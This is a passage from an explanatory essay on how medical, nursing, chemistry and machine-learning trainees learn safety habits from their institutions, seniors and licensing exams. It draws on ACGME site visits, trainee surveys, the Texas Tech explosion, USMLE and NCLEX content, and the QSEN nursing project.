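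However, hospitals didn't have to act on what they heard from ACGME, and on several measures they didn't. The share of residents who heard back about reports fell over a decade of visits. In every round, fewer than 10 percent of hospitals seemed to have a systematic approach to unequal care between groups of patients, although ACGME raised the matter each time. According to Koh and colleagues, hospitals' own improvement projects often follow regulation and performance incentives, such as those for reducing infections or shortening stays. A chief executive with a limited budget will probably deal with the problems that cost the hospital money before the ones in a confidential report from ACGME.

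Hospitals might have done worse without the visits, especially after 2020. But judging by the record, a visit without penalties seems to be a good way to find out what is happening in a hospital and a weak way to get the hospital to spend money on fixing problems. ACGME could have kept residents' answers confidential while making one or two simple duties enforceable, such as replying to every resident who files a report. A hospital could prove from its own records that it had replied, so nobody would have to inform on the hospital.

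### Residency inspection in 2026

ACGME seems to have been moving some way in that direction. In 2024 it proposed rules for a "Primary Clinical Learning Environment", drawing partly on CLER's findings, according to a consulting firm's *ACGME Institutional Requirements Major Changes Summary* (2024). A year earlier, Wagner, Newton and colleagues (2023) had written in *CLER Program Future Directions* that ACGME was redesigning CLER into a new program that would still include site visits. Instead, ACGME ended CLER in the fall of 2025, without giving a reason or mentioning a successor in its announcement.

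Money and paperwork may have played a part. A few months earlier, ACGME's president, Debra Weinstein, had told hospitals and programs in *Letter to the Community* (2025) that ACGME would hold its fees flat despite rising costs and would cut the administrative burden of accreditation. She listed several requirements that it was dropping, including a self-study, but did not mention CLER, so the connection is a guess.

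ACGME still visits programs to check that they comply with its requirements, and these visits can affect accreditation. Each year it randomly selects one to two percent of programs in good standing for a visit. At that rate, a program could expect a random visit once every 50 to 100 years, though ACGME also makes other kinds of visits.

Most of what remains is in the written requirements, and ACGME is revising both sets. A March draft (ACGME, 2026) would allow institutions to assign residents only to places that "facilitate patient safety and health care quality". The penalty could be severe, because an institution that loses its accreditation loses it for all of its programs. But "facilitate" is vague, so a reviewer would have trouble proving that a hospital had failed to do it. ACGME proposed that the revised rules take effect in July 2027, subject to its board's approval.

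The other draft, posted by ACGME in September 2026, covers the common requirements for all residencies. It is open for public comment until 23 October and would take effect in July 2028. Program directors would be responsible for monitoring the learning environment at every site where their residents train, including parts of the hospital where they have little authority. Every resident would have to complete at least one scholarly activity before graduating. Leading a safety or quality improvement project would count, but so would giving a local talk or writing up a case, which most residents would probably find easier.

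Hospitals can collect some of the same information themselves. In *Quality & Safety*, the University of Colorado's Anschutz medical campus says that more than 830 residents and fellows filed 936 safety reports between July and December 2025, and it breaks the total down by department. Other hospitals that do the same could also publish the share of residents who heard back about their reports.

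## What trainees learn from the conduct of senior clinicians

Residents who never hear back about their safety reports learn something nobody meant to teach them. Educators call such lessons the hidden curriculum. According to *Effects of the Hidden Curriculum in Medical Education*, the term came into general use in 1968 through Philip Jackson, an American education researcher who wrote about schools. In medicine, the main writer on the subject is the sociologist Frederic Hafferty.

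### What Hafferty meant by it

In the early 1990s many people wanted medical schools to teach more ethics. Hafferty and Ronald Franks replied in *The hidden curriculum, ethics teaching, and the structure of medical education* (1994) that doctors form most of their professional identity outside the official courses. In *Beyond curriculum reform* (1998), Hafferty argued that a century of changes to courses had mostly failed to change how students trained, and that reformers should look at the whole school as a learning environment.

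Hafferty separated the formal curriculum from an informal and a hidden one. *The Role of the Hidden Curriculum in "On Doctoring" Courses* (Hafferty, Gaufberg and O'Donnell, 2015) adds a null curriculum, which is what students infer from silence.

| Curriculum | Where the lesson comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Courses, objectives and handbooks | A lecturer explains how to report an error |
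| Informal | What people say and do around the trainee | A surgeon says a small slip isn't worth the paperwork |
| Hidden | The organization's structure, rewards and routines | Promotion committees count publications and never ask about error reports |
| Null | What nobody mentions | The team never discusses the error again |

Most people use "hidden curriculum" for everything outside the formal curriculum, and Hafferty and colleagues often do too. In an interview with the AAMC, the association of American medical colleges, Hafferty compared the idea to speed limits, where drivers grow up knowing both the posted limit and the speed at which the police will stop them.

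The hidden curriculum can also teach good habits. A senior doctor who tells a family plainly that she made a mistake probably teaches the resident beside her more than a lecture would. According to Hafferty and colleagues, new trainees quickly notice where practice differs from the official rules, but they notice less as they settle in.

### How a trainee learns not to report

Suppose a new surgical resident attends a session on errors, where she learns how to file a report and why patients should hear about mistakes. She then assists a surgeon who accidentally cuts a patient's bowel and repairs it. He tells the family only that scar tissue made the operation take longer. She doesn't know if he will tell them about the injury later, and she doesn't ask.

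In November another resident reports that a senior doctor ordered the wrong dose of a drug. At the department's next meeting, the senior doctor asks why someone went to the safety office instead of talking to him, and nobody defends the resident. In December the surgeon from the October operation fills in the first resident's evaluation. She will also need a letter from him when she applies for further training.

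In January she orders twice the dose of a blood thinner that she intended, and a nurse catches it in time. The session taught her to report this kind of near miss. But a report would take time and might annoy the people who grade her, and she has never seen one lead to anything. If she keeps quiet, nothing happens to her, and the hospital never finds out that its ordering screen makes the mistake easy. New residents will be watching what she does in a few years, yet the program's records would show that it had taught her to report errors, because she could still pass the quiz.

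Hafferty and colleagues think trainees have good reason to fear offending the faculty who grade them, because a bad assessment can affect where they go next. But some students do object. In one case they describe, an obstetrician let students practice pelvic examinations on anesthetized patients who had not specifically agreed to it. When two students complained, he said the hospital's general consent form covered it and continued the practice. The students took the problem to a confidential discussion group in one of their courses. The group decided that its members would examine only patients whom they had met before surgery and who had agreed to the examination, and told the obstetrician.

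### Surveys of trainees

For *Role-modeling and medical error disclosure* (2014), William Martinez and colleagues sent an anonymous questionnaire to 435 residents at two hospitals and 1,187 students at seven US medical schools, and 884 people replied. Trainees who had seen more bad examples from others had worse attitudes to telling patients about errors. Their odds of having been less than open about a harmful error themselves were also about 37 percent higher. If a hypothetical 20 in 100 trainees would otherwise have hidden something, odds that much higher would make it about 26 in 100.

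The same survey gives some support to formal teaching. Good attitudes had a slightly stronger link with training in how to respond to errors (0.32 on a standardized scale) than with good role models (0.26). The link between bad role models and bad attitudes was also 0.26. The support is limited because attitudes are easier to shift than conduct.

Trainees do not always speak up when they see somebody else do something unsafe. *Speaking up about traditional and professionalism-related patient safety threats* (Martinez, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to 1,800 interns and residents at six US academic medical centers, of whom 47 percent replied. About half of the respondents had seen a conventional safety threat, and 71 percent of those said they had spoken up. Three-quarters had seen unprofessional behavior, but only 46 percent of those said they had spoken up.

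The survey also described two situations and asked what the residents would do. In the first, a clinician contaminates the sterile area while putting a tube into a large vein. *To err is human. To speak up?*, Murphy's article for the American Medical Association, reports that about nine in ten would speak up to a nurse, an intern or another resident, and about six in ten to an attending physician, the senior doctor in charge. In the second, a colleague reads text messages while seeing patients, and only 9 percent would speak up to an attending. Some residents may have thought texting harmless, which would explain only part of the difference, because among those who thought the potential for harm was high, 20 percent would have spoken up to an attending about the texting and 71 percent about the contamination.

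*Speaking up culture of medical students within an academic teaching hospital* (Schwappach, Sendlhofer and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of students in Graz, Austria, about the previous four weeks. Of the 1,524 students invited, 326 took part.

| Happened at least once in four weeks | Terms 5 and 6 | Terms 9 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Saw an error that could have harmed a patient | 36% | 59% |
| Saw a colleague break a safety rule | 57% | 78% |
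| Kept quiet about a safety concern | 48% | 68% |

Older students also saw more errors and more broken rules, which gave them more occasions to keep quiet, so the bottom row doesn't prove that hospitals train students into silence. When Schwappach and colleagues gave all the students the same invented case, in which an attending is about to examine a wound without disinfecting his hands, the older students were no less willing to speak up than the younger ones. Both groups were very unwilling, and their average likelihood of saying something was 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. In the same survey, 69 percent said that they kept concerns to themselves because they couldn't predict how the other person would react.

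Results differ between places. In *Saudi radiology trainees’ insights on safety and professionalism in the workplace*, 58 percent of trainees disagreed that it was difficult to voice safety concerns, and 70 percent felt that colleagues encouraged them to do so. Radiology trainees may have an easier time than surgical trainees, or their departments may be better in this respect.

### What self-report can show

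Surveys are a good way to learn what trainees fear and what they think their seniors want. These beliefs matter even when they are wrong, because a resident who wrongly expects a surgeon to shout at her will still keep quiet.

Surveys are much weaker evidence of what anyone did. Wong and Ginsburg make this point in *Speaking up against unsafe unprofessional behaviours* (2017) about the survey of interns and residents, which relied on self-reports and perceptions. People tend to remember the times they spoke up better than the times they didn't. Around half of the trainees in the two American surveys didn't reply, and more than three-quarters didn't in Graz, so the results may over-represent people with a grievance or a strong interest in safety. A trainee may also misjudge a senior, for example by not knowing that a surgeon who said nothing to a family on Monday told them everything on Tuesday.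 The link between bad role models and hidden errors could also partly run the other way, if trainees who have hidden an error find it comforting to recall that others did too.

In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), researchers taught 55 medical students to burn tissue before cutting it, then had each one assist in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. The surgeon told some students, chosen at random, that their opinion mattered, and told the others to do as he said and save questions for next time. Later he instructed all of them to cut without burning. Of the 28 students he had encouraged, 23 (82 percent) questioned the order and refused to cut, compared with 8 of the 27 he had discouraged (30 percent).

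A few sentences spoken minutes earlier made a large difference. But there was no group with a surgeon who said nothing either way, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from encouragement and how much from discouragement. The students also knew that no patient could be harmed, and the surgeon presumably had no say over their careers. Fewer might have spoken up to a real surgeon who graded them.

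### What hospitals have tried

Training juniors on its own, the easiest remedy, has done little. In *Learning Through Experience*, Brian Wong and colleagues had 49 residents disclose an error to an actor playing a patient. Residents who had attended a half-day workshop on disclosure did no better than the others, which Wong told Relias Media's *Study* he found more disappointing than surprising. Residents credited good role models and the safety culture where they worked.

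*Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) reports a randomized trial of a speaking-up workshop for anesthesiologists who had finished training. The workshop didn't improve how they spoke up in a simulated operation. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) covers attempts to make health care teams feel safer about raising concerns, and *Healthcare Professionals Experience of Psychological Safety, Voice, and Silence* describes the results as mixed.

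Training senior clinicians makes more sense if trainees learn from them. *Error Disclosure Training and Organizational Culture* (2017) reports that after the University of Texas offered its faculty training in disclosing errors, favorable ratings of the culture around disclosing minor errors rose from 33 to 52 percent, and for serious errors from 53 to 70 percent. These ratings are opinions collected before and after the training, so something else may have changed in the meantime, and faculty who had just been trained might have rated the culture more kindly.

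Senior clinicians may also not know what they are teaching. *In the Literature* (2015), a review in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, describes interviews in a psychiatry department. The attending physicians wanted to pass on only good lessons, but students and residents described cynicism and senior doctors who spent little time getting to know patients. The attending physicians who agreed to an interview may have been the good role models, or they may not have known how they came across.

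Somebody could tell senior clinicians when their conduct is unprofessional. Vanderbilt University's medical center lets staff report such conduct by a colleague, and Martinez told Murphy that about 75 percent of people who hear of a concern about themselves attract fewer concerns afterward. This is encouraging, but it is one insider's summary of his own institution's program. People also tend to get reported when they are at their worst, so some would have improved anyway.

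Anonymous reports protect the trainee from the person who grades her, though in a team of four the attending can often guess who wrote one. Nobody can reply directly to an anonymous reporter, which makes it harder to show that the report led to anything, and residents in the 2017 survey were more likely to speak up if they believed it would lead to change. A department could instead announce at its weekly meeting what it had fixed and thank whoever had reported it. There seems to be no trial of this, or of no longer letting clinicians grade trainees who have reported them. Johnson, Malik and colleagues (2018), in *Improving patient safety by enhancing raising concerns at medical school*, describe a milder change at University College London, which asked its students about raising concerns and then revised both the teaching and the reporting route.

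The easiest idea to adopt comes from Martinez's own practice. When he starts with a new team, he tells them that he can make mistakes and that he expects them to speak up. The simulated operation suggests that this is worth the half minute it takes.

### The explosion at Texas Tech

University chemistry laboratories have a similar problem, as an accident at Texas Tech University shows. On 7 January 2010, a fifth-year graduate student there was breaking up lumps in an explosive compound when it detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye. The Department of Homeland Security funded his group's research on detecting explosives.

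According to the Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, the two professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams per batch. The student and a first-year colleague made about 10 grams, a hundred times the limit, so that one batch would be enough for all their tests. They knew that small amounts didn't explode when wet and assumed the same was true of large ones. They didn't ask the professors, and no written rule required them to.

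The professors had told some students the limit aloud, but none of the students the Board interviewed knew of a strict one, so it is only partly right to say, as people sometimes do, that the students ignored the rules. The university's safety plan required written procedures for chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects but not for ones that explode. The university offered a general safety class, but chemistry students did not have to take it.

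Where rules did exist, nobody enforced them. Inspectors often found violations and told the professor and the department chair, but in many cases nothing changed. Some professors thought the inspectors were building a case against them, and said they couldn't "babysit" their students. The safety office could not close a laboratory and had no reporting line to anyone with authority over the faculty.

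Students learned from what they saw. They treated goggles as a personal choice, and the Board noted that the professors did much the same, "thus modeling the behavior". The injured student had taken his goggles off before he went back to stir the compound once more. Weekly group meetings covered results but rarely how students had obtained them. At one of these meetings, about three years earlier, another student had reported accidentally making 30 grams of an explosive. The professor immediately divided it into smaller amounts, but nobody reported the near miss outside the research groups. The student who later lost his fingers was at that meeting. He could have learned that large batches were dangerous, or that the group could deal with such mistakes itself.

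The university then changed some of what it rewards. *Academic Lab Safety Under Examination* (Johnson and Kemsley, 2011) reports that it added safety to professors' annual reports, began discussing whether to count it toward tenure, and moved the safety office under the vice president for research, who controls internal research money. The professors cut their limit to 50 milligrams and put it in writing. Homeland Security, which had required advance approval for research on people and animals but not for work with explosives, now asks for a safety plan. The Chemical Safety Board later decided that the university's new safety plan met its recommendation. The university was right to change its rewards, because professors who need tenure will pay attention to whatever counts toward it.

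### What machine learning students may be learning

Machine learning students also learn from what gets rewarded, and highly cited papers show some of this. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, examined 100 such papers from two leading conferences. The justifications given for the work were mostly performance and similar technical virtues. Fifteen percent of the papers connected the work to a need in society, and 1 percent discussed possible harm. In a survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues of 524 researchers who had published at top conferences, 68 percent thought AI safety deserved higher priority. The two studies used different samples, and a researcher can care about safety and still write a paper about something else. But students read the papers and rarely see the survey answers, so they may not learn that many researchers hold this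 view.

The papers in Birhane's study date from 2019 or earlier. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, began asking for a statement of each paper's broader impact, and a year later it made the question part of a checklist. More recent papers would probably do better on this count, though students who write a sentence for a checklist may learn only how to write such sentences.

Trainees also learn from how companies compete for benchmark rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Companies could keep the weaker scores private. If chance typically moves a score by about 10 points, the best of 27 equally good models would score about 20 points too high. The site's operators disputed parts of the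 paper. Introductory courses warn students against picking the best of many test results, yet a leading company apparently did so in public with little penalty.

There is less evidence on release dates. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but this is one person's view of one company at one time. Interns presumably learn from seeing whether a team skips a test to meet a launch date or misses the date to finish the test, but no one seems to have counted how often they see either.

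We can only guess what students conclude from any of this, and they may discount it. Rewards in machine learning have also changed conduct for the better. When NeurIPS began expecting authors to share their code in 2019, the proportion of accepted papers with shared code rose from about half to nearly three-quarters, according to Joelle Pineau and colleagues, who ran the effort.

A university could easily find out more by adapting the 2014 questionnaire on medical errors for its doctoral students. It could ask whether they have seen a supervisor leave an embarrassing result out of a paper, what happened to anyone who objected, and whether they have since left out such a result themselves.

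## Licensing and board examinations

If national examinations include questions on patient safety, a resident has a reason to learn the subject even on a ward where nobody takes it seriously, because the surgeon who grades her has no say over the examinations. Her medical school also has a reason to teach it, since applicants and accreditors look at how many of its graduates pass.

### Do examinations change what schools teach?

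In 1983 David Newble and Kerry Jaeger described what happened when the University of Adelaide's medical school replaced its final-year clinical examination with ratings by the doctors who supervised students on the wards. Hardly anyone failed the ratings, so students put their effort into the written papers, which they thought they could fail, instead of spending more time with patients. When the school introduced a new clinical examination, they went back to the wards. The evidence comes from one school and largely from students' accounts of their own habits, but it suggests that students study whatever they might fail, even if their teachers think something else matters more.

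From 2004, US medical students had to pass Step 2 Clinical Skills, a licensing exam in which they questioned and examined actors playing patients. Some schools reported expanding their own teaching and testing of these skills in response. Tsichlis, Del Re and Carmody (2021) conclude in *The Past, Present, and Future of the United States Medical Licensing Examination* that the requirement "likely improved some elements of medical education". The effect is hard to establish more firmly because every school faced the new exam at the same time, leaving no comparison group.

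In nursing, state boards can act against a school if too few of its graduates pass the national exam on the first attempt, and many set the threshold at around 80 percent. Schools can respond by teaching better, but some have kept weak students from graduating until they pass a commercial practice exam, which raises the pass rate without improving the teaching. There seems to be little research on how the nursing exam affects what schools teach about safety.

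Residency programs give medical students a further reason to care about their scores. *Residency Program Director Perspectives on Changes to US Medical Licensing Examination* (Wang, Karunungan and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2018 survey in which 78 percent of program directors cited the Step 1 exam when reviewing applicants and 70 percent cited Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (CK). Step 1 has since become pass/fail, but Step 2 CK still gives a numerical score, so students who want a competitive residency now have more reason to study for it.

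### How much of each exam covers safety

| Exam | Who takes it | Number of questions | Share on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 CK | Medical students | Up to 318 | 5–7% |
| NCLEX-RN | New registered nurses | 85–150 | 10–16% |
| Fundamentals of Engineering (FE), chemical version | Engineering students and recent graduates who want a license | 110 | 5–7% |
| Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE), chemical version | Engineers with about four years' experience who want a license | 80 | 5–8% |

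The Step 2 CK figure comes from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) outline, *Step 2 CK Exam Content*. It amounts to about 16 to 22 questions on patient safety and systems-based practice combined. Systems-based practice is the residency competency on how the organization around a doctor works. Another 3 to 5 percent of the exam covers practice-based learning and improvement.

This is enough to make a student read a chapter on patient safety, but students can pass without knowing the subject. Step 2 CK has one overall pass mark, roughly 60 percent of questions right. A student who missed every safety question but got 65 percent of the others right would still score about 61 percent.

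The nursing figure is higher partly because the category is broader, including infection control, falls, restraints and hazardous materials as well as preventing and reporting errors. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing, which runs the exam, proposed to keep the percentages unchanged for 2026, though it added the word "prevention" to the category's name (NCSBN, 2025).

Specialty boards set their own examinations, which physicians take around the end of residency, and safety is usually a small part of them. The American Board of Internal Medicine has treated safety as a theme across questions on the heart, lungs and other organs. Medical schools can also buy subject exams for their students from NBME, one of the two organizations behind the USMLE. Its family medicine exam groups patient safety with communication and medical ethics in a block that makes up only 5 to 10 percent of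 the questions.

### What a safety question can test

Here is an invented question of the kind a medical student might meet:

A nurse is about to flush a patient's intravenous line with what she thinks is salt water. A colleague notices that the vial contains concentrated potassium chloride, which can stop the heart. Vials of the two solutions have similar caps and sit side by side on a shelf. Which change is most likely to prevent this error from happening again?

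- A. Send the nurse on a medication safety course.
- B. Put a warning poster above the shelf.
- C. Tell staff to read every label twice.
- D. Remove concentrated potassium from the ward and have the pharmacy supply it already diluted.
- E. Have a second nurse check every flush.

The answer is D. A student who blames errors on careless people will probably choose A or C. E is the best wrong answer because a second check catches some errors, but that check depends on two busy people paying attention every time. With D, a tired nurse can't pick up the dangerous vial because it isn't there. The question tests the useful idea that removing a hazard works better than reminding people about it.

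The question doesn't test whether the student would notice the vials, because it points them out. It also doesn't test whether she would report the near miss or persuade a reluctant pharmacy to change what it stocks. She may answer correctly without understanding the idea, because students who practice on enough questions learn to choose the answer that changes the system and blames nobody, which is the correct answer here.

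A better question would describe a case where the shortcut could give the wrong answer. Suppose the ward is an intensive care unit where patients sometimes need potassium within minutes. Removing it could cause harm, so the student has to weigh one risk against another. The best answer might be to keep the potassium on the unit, but in a locked drawer and in ready-mixed bags. Such questions are harder to write, because experts have to agree on a single best answer.

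### The engineering exam that most chemical engineers skip

The two engineering exams in the table are steps toward a license as a professional engineer. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) runs both. The chemical version of the FE exam has five to eight questions on safety, health and environment, and it includes inherently safer design, which means designing a hazard out of a plant, under process design (NCEES, 2022). The PE exam has four to six questions on the same broad area, and its topics include reactivity hazards (NCEES, 2022), the subject that the engineers at T2 Laboratories had missed.

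Few chemical engineers need a license. Drnevich (2017), in the lecture slides *FE Exam and PE Licensure*, cites Indiana's exemption for some engineering work done within a business and says other states have similar ones. In a 2019 column, *What Students and Faculty Should Know About Professional Licensure*, Wagner, Parrish and Bullard write that most chemical engineering students know very little about licensing, and that many of those who know about it think it is only for civil engineers. A license matters mainly to consultants, people who work with government and, in some states, those who take charge of a project. AIChE (2013) recommends that its members get one, but most employers don't require it.

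Nobody seems to publish the share of graduates who sit the FE exam, but comparing exam and degree counts gives a rough estimate. In the year to September 2024, 1,651 people with accredited degrees took the chemical version for the first time, according to NCEES's *Squared* (2025). US universities awarded 7,766 bachelor's degrees in chemical engineering, according to the American Society for Engineering Education's *Engineering & Engineering Technology by the Numbers, 2024* (2025). That is about one first-time exam for every five degrees. In civil engineering the ratio was nearly one to one, with 11,895 first-time takers with accredited degrees and 12,315 degrees awarded, including combined civil and environmental degrees. Both ratios are approximate because some people take the exam years after graduating or take a different version.

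The gap is wider for the PE exam. For the following year, NCEES's *Squared* (2026) reports 451 first-time takers in chemical engineering and more than 13,000 across the branches of civil engineering.

The FE exam could still influence departments, because NCEES sends them free reports on how their students did in each subject, and many departments use the results in accreditation. But in a class of 40, about eight students would take the exam, and they would answer about 50 questions in total on safety, health and environment. Chance alone could easily move their score by five or ten percentage points. They are also volunteers, so they are probably not typical of the class. A department would learn more by giving all 40 students a few safety questions of its own. Machine learning has no license, so its departments lack even this weak pressure.

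### Did the exams lead or follow?

In medicine, the licensing exam seems mostly to have followed *To Err Is Human* and the new residency competencies. An anonymous blog's copy of the Step 2 CK outline, *USMLE Step 2CK Content* (2008), includes patient safety and handovers, so examiners had added them by then, though perhaps not long before. In November 2020, the exam began to include more questions on patient safety and systems-based practice, without adding new topics, according to *Step 2 CK Exam Updates* by the test preparation company Blueprint Prep. USMLE's *Understanding the Content Areas* (2025) lists their share of the exam as 5 to 10 percent in March 2025, and the upper limit has since fallen to 7 percent.

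The nursing and chemical engineering exams covered some safety early on. The nursing exam had a category for safety and infection control in the 1990s. In the mid-2000s, about 5 percent of the chemical engineering questions on the FE exam seem to have covered safety, health and environment, several years before ABET required departments to teach process hazards. But the FE exam was optional, and its few safety questions were evidently not enough to make most departments require a process safety course.

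Examiners have good reasons to follow what schools teach, since they have to defend their questions as relevant to current practice and it would be unfair to fail students on something they were never taught. But examiners can also lead, as they did with the clinical skills exam. They may now be doing so with nutrition, which medical schools have long taught very little. The current Step 2 CK outline gives nutrition 15 to 20 percent of questions, and USMLE ties these to competencies that an expert group published in 2024. The US health secretary publicly called for nutrition in licensing exams in August 2025, so politics may have played a part. Each nutrition question also counts toward another category, such as the heart, so the figure is less dramatic than it looks. It is too early to know whether schools will teach more nutrition as a result.

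### Criticisms and the examiners' replies

The main criticism of these examinations is that candidates can know the right answer and still not act on it. Most of the residents who told researchers they would not challenge an attending physician could probably have picked "speak up" on a multiple-choice question.

Examiners can reply that scores predict something about later practice. In a 2014 study of international medical graduates, John Norcini and colleagues found that patients with heart attacks or heart failure were slightly less likely to die if their doctor had a higher Step 2 CK score. Norcini's employer was affiliated with the organization that certifies these graduates, partly on the basis of this exam. The study used total scores, so it can't show that the safety questions made any difference.

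The best evidence on conduct comes from a Canadian clinical skills exam in which actors played patients. In 2007 Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues reported that doctors with low communication marks on this national exam later attracted more complaints to regulators. This suggests that the exam measured something that mattered to patients, though it doesn't prove that preparing for it improved anyone's conduct. Canada and the US both ended their clinical skills exams in 2021. According to Tsichlis and colleagues, many American students had deeply disliked the US exam from the start. It cost them about $1,300 plus travel, and nearly all US students passed. When the USMLE's sponsors dropped it, they said that other parts of the licensing exam would continue to test communication and clinical reasoning. Students take those parts on a computer, so the licensing exam no longer requires them to explain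 anything to a person.

Critics also complain that exam outlines lag behind practice. USMLE (2024) replies that it continually reviews its exams to keep them relevant as practice guidelines change. In nursing, a committee drafts each new test plan, and regulators comment on it before the organization's delegates vote. The last two took effect in 2023 and 2026. Engineering outlines change more slowly. The one for the chemical PE exam dates from January 2020, and NCEES began surveying chemical engineers in May 2025 to update it.

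Such surveys keep an exam close to current practice but make it harder for the exam to change that practice. If few engineers analyze reactive hazards in their jobs, a survey will tend to rank the subject low, even if more engineers should be doing it. NCEES (2025) also addressed its survey to licensed engineers, which leaves out most chemical engineers who work in plants.

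## The Quality and Safety Education for Nurses project

In 2005 a group of American nursing professors began defining what every new nurse should be able to do about safety, though no regulator had asked them to. They called the project Quality and Safety Education for Nurses (QSEN), and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health charity, paid for it.

### Why the professors did not wait

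Two years earlier, the Institute of Medicine had called for all health professionals to learn a common set of competencies. Medicine could act on this because its schools, residencies and specialty boards had agreed on similar lists. Cronenwett, Sherwood and colleagues (2007) wrote in *Quality and Safety Education for Nurses* that nursing had no such agreement. Nurses cared a great deal about safety, but they had few ideas about what to teach, how to teach it or how to tell whether students had learned it, so a regulator would have had no specific safety teaching to require.

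The professors wrote the definitions first, hoping that licensing boards and accreditors would adopt them later. They also involved some of these bodies early, which may have mattered as much as the funding. Contributors to the definitions included Geraldine Bednash of the American Association of Colleges of Nursing (AACN), which writes the national standards for bachelor's degrees in nursing, and someone from North Carolina's licensing board.

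The project settled on six competencies:

- patient-centered care, which treats the patient as a full partner in decisions
- teamwork and collaboration
- evidence-based practice, which combines research findings with clinical experience and the patient's wishes
- quality improvement
- safety
- informatics, the use of information technology in care

The Institute of Medicine's list had five competencies, and safety was not a separate one. Cronenwett and colleagues added it because nursing schools taught safety almost entirely as a matter of one nurse caring well for one patient. Students learned the "five rights" of giving medicine (right patient, drug, dose, route and time) but little about why a careful nurse might still get one wrong.

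Cronenwett, who led the project, gave pressure sores as an example in UNC School of Nursing's *Quality Safety and Education for Nurses Initiative Celebrates 10 Years*. Patients who can't move develop these sores unless somebody turns them often. A good nurse turns her patients during her shift, and one who also thinks about the system leaves a note for the next shift, finds out whether her ward has more sores than other wards, and looks for ways to prevent them across the hospital.

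### Inside the safety competency

Each competency has a list of statements under three headings: knowledge, skills and attitudes. Safety has 20 statements. The table gives one from each heading, with an activity that could teach it.

| Part | What a new nurse should have | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understands how to trace the causes of an error | Students draw a flowchart of a care process, such as preparing a patient to go home, and mark where it could fail |
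| Skill | Takes part in a root cause analysis instead of blaming someone | Students analyze a medication error, real or invented, and propose a change to the ward |
| Attitude | Values being checked by others, including patients and families | After a shift, students write about a time when someone caught their mistake or they caught someone else's |

Suppose a student almost gives insulin to the wrong patient because two patients named Garcia are in neighboring beds. In a root cause analysis, the class might notice that the labels show the surname in large type and the date of birth in small type, and that nobody had thought to separate the two patients.

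The attitude is the hardest part to assess. A student who resents being checked can write a good paragraph about how grateful she was, and her instructor would have to watch her on the ward to notice the resentment.

### Schools that thought they already taught it

Before writing the statements, the project surveyed the heads of nursing programs, giving them only the names and short definitions of the competencies. The vast majority said their programs already covered the competencies, and most were satisfied with the results.

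Cronenwett and colleagues did not believe the earlier results, so they showed a draft of the detailed statements to nursing faculty from 16 universities, who all said that their students were not learning these things. Faculty at the project leaders' own schools said the same. They had thought they were teaching the competencies, but they did not understand some of the basic concepts and could not name any methods they used to teach them. A group of new graduates doubted that their professors had the expertise to teach some of the material. In September 2006, more than 100 faculty members at a national meeting heard both sets of results and agreed with the discussion groups.

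These groups were small, and the people who ran them expected this answer. But the contrast is still useful for finding out whether a subject is being taught. Almost every nursing school will say yes if asked whether it teaches safety, but the question of whether its students have ever taken part in a root cause analysis is much harder to answer wrongly.

### From 15 schools to national standards

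| Step | When | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group writes the competencies | 2005–2007 | Published in a journal and on a free website |
| Pilot schools try out ways to teach them | 2007–2008 | 15 schools |
| AACN and accreditors revise their standards | 2008 | Accredited nursing programs |
| Regional institutes train faculty | 2010–2012 | Planned for 1,200 faculty members |
| Textbooks adopt the competencies | By 2012–2013 | No published count |

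According to Dolansky and Moore, in *Quality and Safety Education for Nurses (QSEN)*, the pilot schools developed and tested teaching methods together, then posted them on the project's website for others to use. By 2013 the website had more than 100 of them. The faculty institutes trained teachers to train their colleagues back home. There were books devoted to the subject, and at least one general textbook on medical and surgical nursing also adopted the competencies, so they could reach students whose professors had never heard of the project.

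The change in standards almost certainly reached more schools than any other step. In 2008 AACN published a new edition of its *Essentials*, the document that sets out what a bachelor's program in nursing should teach, and expected graduates to have knowledge and skills in quality improvement and patient safety. *Improvements in Educational Preparedness* (Djukic, Kovner and colleagues, 2013) reports that the two main accreditors of the time also revised their standards in 2008 to emphasize quality and safety. One of them, the Commission on Collegiate Nursing Education, expects bachelor's programs to build their curriculum on the *Essentials*. The other, run by the National League for Nursing, also accredited two-year associate degrees and hospital diplomas, and about 60 percent of the new nurses in the paper's survey had started with one of these.

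It is hard to say how much of this the project caused. AACN already had a task force on patient safety, which had added examples to the previous *Essentials* by 2006. The new standards also came at least a year before the institutes, so many schools had to teach the subject before anyone had offered to train their faculty.

### How far schools integrated it

In 2017 the project and the National League for Nursing surveyed the League's members, and 2,037 replied. Altmiller and Armstrong (2018) report in *The 2017 National QSEN Faculty Assessment* that many teachers had brought the competencies into their programs to some degree, but a large number said they had done so in only parts of the curriculum. Few had received formal training, and many had taught themselves. Twelve years into the project, 133 respondents, about 7 percent, did not know what QSEN was. The share among all nursing teachers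 is probably higher, since people who had never heard of the project had less reason to answer.

Respondents named patient-centered care, evidence-based practice and safety as the competencies most visible in their programs, and quality improvement and informatics as the least visible. This fits the pattern from 2007, because nursing teachers had always believed they taught patient-centered care and safety. Quality improvement was new to most of them, and it requires data from a real ward. *Development and Testing of the Quality Improvement Self-efficacy Inventory* reports that, in a survey of faculty at the training events, more than 30 percent of schools had not integrated quality improvement at all, even though they had cared enough to send someone.

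### What graduates say they can do

Djukic and colleagues surveyed 117 hospital nurses licensed in 2004–05 and 424 licensed in 2007–08, all in the same 15 states, and asked how well their nursing programs had prepared them.

| Share who felt "very prepared" | Licensed 2004–05 | Licensed 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 71% | 71% |
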